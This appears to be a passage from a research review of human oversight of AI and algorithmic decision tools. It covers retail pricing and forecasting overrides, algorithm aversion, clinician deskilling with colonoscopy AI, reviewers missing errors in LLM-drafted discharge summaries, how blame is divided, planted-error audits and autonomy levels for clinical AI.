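The software's screen had copied the layout of Zara's old reports, which prominently displayed stock and speed of sales. In summer 2011, Zara added the figure the software was designed to maximise, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's value at regular prices. If stock worth €100,000 at regular prices had brought in €55,000 so far, the manager saw 55.

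This feedback did not significantly change how often franchise managers followed the recommendations, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. A year later, Zara also showed managers their own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year, so a manager who saw 55 beside last year's 60 knew that she was behind. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other managers' share, and almost matched it.

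Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers could not interpret the revenue figure until they had something to compare it with. The gap between the two groups had barely moved after the first change, which supports this conclusion. But Zara made each change for everyone at once, so the study compares two kinds of manager who saw the same screen. Managers of Zara's own stores had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case 9.5 points is an underestimate.

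The increase was largest, at 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, while the figure for those who had followed it most fell by 5 points. Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since managers with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. This affects the comparison between franchise managers more than it affects the average increase.

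The reference point changed what managers paid attention to and probably made them care less about emptying the shelves, but it contained no information about whether a particular recommendation was right. After both changes, managers still followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

### Merchants who kept products in stores

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a stronger, randomised test of discretion at a retailer of car replacement parts. When the retailer's software recommended removing a part, merchants, the staff who choose which products to stock, could decide to keep it. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant's decision in the rest.

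The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The retailer picked the stores at random, so this is stronger evidence than Zara's records that overrides can cause losses. The calculation depends on the cost of keeping a part in stock, but the pattern held at higher and lower assumed costs.

Merchants' overrides reduced profits overall, but they increased profits on parts whose sales were still growing. The losses came from parts whose sales had levelled off or were falling. Per part in each store, the gain on growing parts was larger than the loss on the others, which implies that growing parts were a small share of the total.

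A likely reason is that sales history is a poor guide to demand when a product's market is changing. A part for a recent car model may have sold slowly because few of those cars have needed repairs. A merchant who knows how many are on the road can expect demand to rise. She is less likely to know anything the sales figures don't reflect about a part that has sold steadily for ten years.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports similar results from another large retailer. Managers improved on the model's forecasts when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they responded to pressure from others in the business or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. Suppliers who adjusted credit lines also did best with customers the model had little information about.

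The car-parts retailer could therefore let merchants overrule the software only on growing products. It would need to test that rule separately, because merchants might behave differently with fewer decisions to make, or start describing doubtful products as growing.

### Averaging instead of adjusting

A manager who has information the software lacks can still use it badly. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 sandwiches, and the manager knows that a street festival will add 40. The forecast doesn't account for the festival but is right about ordinary demand, so she should order 140. Instead she treats 140 and 100 as competing estimates, averages them and orders 120.

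Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting. A person who does it makes a forecast of

*w* × her own forecast + (1 − *w*) × the software's forecast,

and uses much the same weight *w* whether or not she has special information. Here *w* is one half. The trouble becomes clearer if she does the same in an ordinary week, when she has no special information but a vague feeling that sales will reach 120:

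| | Software's forecast | Her own forecast | Average | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival week | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| Ordinary week | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |

The manager relies on the software too much in the festival week and too little in the ordinary week. No fixed weight on her own forecast would get both weeks right, because the right weight is 1 in the festival week and 0 in the ordinary week. If she starts from the software's forecast and adds only the effect of the festival, she orders 140 for the festival week and 100 for the ordinary one.

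In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants saw an algorithm's forecasts while predicting demand for 20 products. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which made their errors 20% to 61% larger. The researchers then tested two remedies in further experiments. Telling people which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, reduced errors by 25%. Steering them away from averaging, so that they adjusted the forecast only for information the algorithm lacked, reduced errors by 34%.

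The first remedy matters because a manager has to know whether the forecast already includes the festival. If the festival takes place every year and the software has learned the pattern, the forecast will already be 140, and she will order 180 if she adds another 40. This resembles the double counting that misled radiologists who saw an AI's probability beside an X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of the same problem, in which the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

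A retailer can also ask managers only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose this method in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and prove that it gives more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast when people's judgements contain random error. Suppose the manager misjudges ordinary demand as 85 but correctly expects the festival to add 40. Her complete forecast would be 125, which includes her mistake about ordinary demand. If she gives only the adjustment of 40, the software adds it to its own forecast of 100 and predicts 140.

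A weakness of this approach as a form of oversight is that it relies on the software working. If a data error turns the forecast of 100 into 10, a manager who only adds 40 for the festival will order 50. She needs a separate way to report that the forecast looks wrong, and someone has to respond before the order goes out.

The manager's estimate that a festival will add 40 sales may also be wrong, but if she records the reason and the amount, the retailer can check it later. The retailer has to record when products sell out, because a manager who orders 120 sandwiches and sells them all looks accurate even if 20 more customers wanted one.

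### A little control over the forecast

People may accept a tool even if it limits how far they can override it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people care about having some control but are surprisingly indifferent to how much. In their first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 school students in a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, but knew that these were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

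When participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. That share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2.

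Participants who could adjust the model were more accurate than those who could not, mainly because more of them used it. Their adjustments did little to improve it. A third experiment, with 818 online workers, makes this clearer. After a first round of ten forecasts, which also earned bonuses for accuracy, participants chose how to make ten more:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
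|---|---|
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants picked their own method, so some of the other differences may reflect who chose which method. But the researchers randomly offered participants either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better overall. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people often made the model's forecasts worse, but argue that this may be worth accepting to get them to use it.

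Letting staff make only small changes to a model's recommendations is reasonable if the model is good and staff would otherwise ignore it, but it is a poor basis for oversight. Someone who can move a forecast by 2 percentiles can't correct an error of 17. If the model recommends 100 sandwiches on the day of a festival, a manager with a 10% limit can order only 110, even if she knows she will need far more. Dietvorst and colleagues note that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the model lacks.

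Participants who could adjust the model in the first round were also more satisfied with the process, and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, than those who couldn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts in that round and so got no feedback on their own accuracy. Still, an employer could raise staff's trust in a model by letting them adjust it, without making them any better at catching its errors.

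A retailer could keep the benefit by letting managers make small changes freely and larger ones if they give a specific reason, such as a festival or a broken freezer. It should test this with its own managers first, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied students and online workers, and call for research with professional forecasters. Zara's managers could change any price, but those in franchise countries still did not follow most of the advice.

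### Dashboards and conversational assistants

Managers can increasingly choose between reading figures on a dashboard and asking a chatbot about them. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 134 industrial decision-makers in a simulated factory. Each participant used either a dashboard or a language-model assistant to complete three tasks, each requiring more information than the last.

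The chatbot made the work feel less demanding than the dashboard did, and people finished the easier tasks faster with it. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex, plausibly because a chatbot can quickly find one figure, such as yesterday's output, while a dashboard keeps many figures in view for someone who has to compare them. Neither format consistently led to more accurate decisions. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that a manager can ask a question and then check the answer against the data.

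Participants also reported their intended reliance, meaning how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. They did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for those decisions. The experiment did not measure how often people followed right or wrong advice, and the dashboard contained no AI whose recommendations they could accept or reject. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a manager would override a bad price more readily if a chatbot suggested it.

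Intentions may also be a poor guide where use of a tool is compulsory, because workers can rely on it every day without trusting it. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company. The company had used an AI for more than four years to predict how well each advertisement would perform. The designers had to revise their work in response to its score, which sometimes conflicted with their own judgement of good design.

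## What a checking job does to skill, motivation and blame

The graphic designers had worked with their AI for years, but most experiments on oversight last an hour or two. That is too short to show how a checking job changes the person who does it. Checkers may get worse at the task they are checking, lose interest in checking, or be blamed for errors they had little chance of catching.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

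During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which she finds at least one. It is a common measure of skill because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

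| | Before the tool | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

On AI-free days, the rate was 6 percentage points lower than before the tool was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists came to depend on the tool and were less focused without it. They call this deskilling, but if the tool caused the fall, a lapse in attention is a more likely reason than lost skill, because doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like.

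The study was observational, so something else may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the endoscopists were busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

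The results from the days with AI make this explanation more plausible. In a randomised trial, the same tool had raised detection by about 20%. A similar gain would have taken these centres from 28% to about 34%, but they reached only 25%. Either the endoscopists had got worse both with and without the tool, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so any extra misses were probably among the less dangerous growths.

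### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

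| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced endoscopists were significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced group, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate.

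Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any lapse in their attention could have faded. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegians, and if they had largely ignored it, they would not have come to depend on it. A fall in the detection of polyps under 5 mm would also not have shown up in the Norwegian study.

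*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, is a closer match because its centre had AI in half of its examination rooms. It found no decline in adenoma detection over three years in procedures without AI, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved. Gains from three years of practice could have hidden some harm caused by the tool, but the result makes a large and lasting loss of skill less likely. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

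van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that some loss of practice is acceptable. When a tool reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. The danger comes when the tool fails and nobody can do without it. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

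The Polish endoscopists already did almost half of their procedures without AI. If the tool did cause the fall, this regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and practice sessions might need to include feedback on what the doctor missed. The case for separate audits is stronger, because they would let a hospital detect the fall whatever its cause.

### Overseeing an AI that grades exams

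People can lose interest in checking even if they keep their skill. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked six computer science students and six psychology researchers to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. All 12 had graded tests before. They received 82 answers on paper, a model solution and the points the AI had given. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

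Most of the graders nevertheless began to grade every answer themselves and compare their points with the AI's. They found this inefficient because it added a comparison to all the original work. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One blamed the layout, saying it looked like an ordinary exam and brought back old grading habits.

On reflection, the participants preferred to check a selection, such as unusual answers, tests with zero or full points, and students just below the pass mark. Their goals also affected how they felt about the work. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. Another tried to stop students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

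From the discussions that followed, Faas and colleagues identified four needs:

- a clear idea of the overseer's role and responsibilities;
- an understanding of what the AI does well and badly, and how it reaches a grade;
- a chance to contribute something meaningful;
- contact with other overseers and with students, and for some participants a more human-like exchange with the AI.

The researchers connect these needs to SMART, a work psychology model in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, involves relationships and makes tolerable demands. The middle column of the table comes mostly from screens the participants designed, and the last column from the researchers' discussion of the wider job.

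| Feature of good work | On the screen | In the job |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | A varied mix of answers, with borderline cases in their own area | Other tasks alongside oversight |
| Mastery | The AI's average certainty for each exercise, and the effect of each correction on the results | Training, and feedback from supervisors |
| Autonomy | Sorting, filtering and saving cases for later | Clear limits on what the overseer may decide |
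| Relationships | Ways to share odd answers with colleagues and add comments for students | Contact with colleagues during other work |
| Tolerable demands | Reminders to stop, and no "accept" button on each test | A workload that one person can manage |

Two groups left out an "accept" button because having one on every test would imply that the overseer should judge every test. One group also wanted overseers to ask the AI to regrade an answer instead of changing the points themselves. Both choices shift the overseer's job from grading tests a second time to looking for patterns in the AI's mistakes.

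Checking only a sample of decisions can conflict with the law. Under California's definition of human involvement, for example, the reviewer has to analyse the output behind the decision, and someone who samples one case in ten has not done that for the other nine. An overseer who looks only at students just below the pass mark will save some of them from failing, but won't notice if the AI is too harsh on the best answers. Including a few randomly chosen tests would help.

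The study was small, concerned education, and was too short to show how people feel after months of checking. It also didn't measure how many grading errors the participants caught, so it can't show whether a more satisfying screen makes oversight more effective. Faas and colleagues point out that a friendly AI "colleague" might make oversight less effective by encouraging overreliance.

### Signing off a draft

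Many doctors now do a similar task with text, correcting and signing documents that language models write. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv, October 2026) describes a randomised trial at a children's emergency department. Doctors wrote the discharge documents for 59 children from standard templates and edited AI drafts for another 58.

The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, which sounds diligent. How well they did depended on the kind of error:

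| Error in the AI draft | Errors | Caught by the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the patient's record | 22 | 18 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 |

Even with so few errors, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but she has less reason to question a wrongly expanded abbreviation because it looks like a tidier version of something she wrote. After review, 20 of the 44 errors remained. None of the errors in the final medical records was serious, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

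*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites an experiment in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in text from GPT-4o. They did no better when more was at stake for the patient.

Editing can also remove good material. In a South Korean study summarised by JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and also edited AI drafts. Independent physicians then rated the notes for completeness on a five-point scale. The edited notes scored 4.23, higher than the handwritten notes (4.03) but lower than the unedited drafts (4.34). The physicians may have made the same mistake as workers who override right answers, though some of what they cut may have been clutter.

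Drafts also do not always save much time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a Kyoto trial that 17 eye doctors completed, those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who started from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. They took longer on referrals. A hospital that introduces drafts to save time may therefore save it only if its doctors check less.

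### Who takes the blame

Someone who signs a text also becomes answerable for it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who used AI in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decision and answered for it, but the bankers had to explain loan refusals that software had decided. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers stay accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI.

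Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They received much of the blame, although the system's design had given them few chances to maintain the skill they needed.

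Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI can increase the blame on a doctor. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI, and 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. If the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

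A radiologist who expects such jurors has a reason to follow flags she doubts, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Suppose that a miss is normally 19 times as bad for her as a false alarm, and that the harm to her from a miss rises in proportion to her chance of losing in court. An AI flag then makes a miss about 30% worse for her, and the probability of disease at which she orders another test falls from 5% to about 3.9%. The shift is small for one patient but applies to every flagged scan.

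Rejecting an AI's advice doesn't always bring more blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged her less liable if she followed the advice than if she rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce her perceived liability. The study used short written cases, whereas real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other.

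### One responsible professional or several

In a 2024 policy that Ashoo quotes, the Federation of State Medical Boards in the US says that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. The Federation accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain how the AI reached its answer, but says she must still justify her decision.

There are good reasons to hold the doctor responsible. A patient knows whom to ask for an explanation, and the doctor has a strong incentive to look at the case before she signs. She also knows things about the patient that the hospital's managers and the developer don't. If several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others, and the patient may wait years for compensation.

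But making someone responsible for errors prevents them only if she can catch them or change what causes them. A doctor can question an odd recommendation for one patient, but she can't see that an update has made the tool worse across the hospital, and she may not control how many drafts she has to sign in an hour. Suppose a model expands abbreviations wrongly in 500 discharge summaries a year. Doctors who catch errors as often as those in the trial would miss about 360, while the developer could prevent most of the errors with one correction. If only the doctors are held responsible, the developer has less reason to make that correction.

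The two positions can be combined because a medical licence and liability for damages are separate. A board can discipline a doctor for signing without reading, and a court can make the hospital pay for giving her an impossible workload. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured patient can also claim against the maker of a defective tool.

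A fair division of blame would hold the doctor responsible for what a competent reviewer could have noticed in the time available, the hospital for time, training and monitoring, and the developer for faults in the tool. Judging the doctor this way requires knowing what competent reviewers notice. If most doctors miss a certain kind of error, it is hard to call one of them careless for missing it.

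### What an employer can do

Few employers seem to collect that information. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. The title overstates the finding, since a hospital may monitor a tool without publishing how, but other hospitals still have few published examples to copy.

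In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors in reviewers' work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must leave the decision to a person. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a hospital, the software would have to reveal and remove each planted error as soon as the doctor had decided, before it could affect a patient.

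Getting a useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate takes time. At one planted error a day, 20 errors take four working weeks, and if she catches 16 of them, her true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. A hospital that planted only unsupported statements in discharge summaries would conclude that its doctors catch about 80% of errors and would miss the problem with abbreviations. It could find that problem by comparing a sample of unedited drafts and signed versions with the patients' records.

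Researchers have used planted errors to measure performance, as in Qazi and colleagues' chatbot trial, but this doesn't show whether planting errors routinely makes staff better at catching real ones. It might help by keeping staff alert, or it might make them reject more good advice, so an employer should count both the real errors staff catch and the good advice they reject.

Monitoring across many cases can reveal faults that no single reviewer would notice, as Schlicker and colleagues suggested after their participants missed the breakdown of the heart-sound AI. Suppose 40 doctors each review 10 results a day and override 5% of them. If a fault doubles that rate, each doctor goes from one override every two days to one a day, which she could easily put down to chance. Across the hospital, overrides rise from about 20 a day to 40, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

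Override rates rise only if doctors still reject the AI's wrong answers, so a hospital should also compare the AI's output with what later happened to patients. University of Michigan researchers did this for past hospital stays and showed how many sepsis cases the Epic model missed.

Someone must then have the authority to act on the result. An employer can name a person who may switch the tool off and agree in advance on what evidence would justify it, so that she doesn't have to argue the case from scratch while the tool is doing harm. Reviewers also need protected time that managers can't fill with other work. The Duke nurses who screened sepsis warnings could read a patient's chart before calling a doctor because checking was part of their job. The case for both measures is strong, but it rests on reasoning and examples like Duke's. A trial could easily test protected time by giving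 some reviewers fewer cases per hour and comparing how many errors each group catches.

### From advice to action

These measures become more important as tools begin to act on their own advice. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level autonomy scale for clinical AI. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
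|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Present information | Shows a patient's kidney results over time |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommend | Suggests a lower dose |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a person must approve | Fills in the new prescription for the doctor to sign |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without approval for each case | Adjusts the dose within a range the doctor has set |
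| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt as circumstances change | Changes drugs and follow-up tests as the patient responds |

The levels apply to a particular action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for appointment reminders. Liu and Liu put the most emphasis on two steps. From A1 to A2, the AI starts preparing actions that are ready to carry out, and a person must give informed approval for each one. From A2 to A3, that approval is no longer required.

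For each action, a hospital would record what the AI may do and under what conditions, much like a nurse's scope of practice. It would also write a safety case linking that permission to evidence from where the AI is used. If the evidence no longer held, the hospital would reduce the AI's autonomy or suspend it. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and they don't treat the higher levels as a goal. They also call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same tool the same way, and of how the scale affects care.

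The difference between A2 and A3 is less clear in practice than on paper. A doctor who approves every prepared prescription without reading it has in effect delegated the decision, although the hospital's records still show an A2 tool with a human in control. Planting wrong prescriptions among the prepared ones would reveal this. If doctors approve nearly all of them, the hospital should ask for the evidence it would require for a tool that acts alone.
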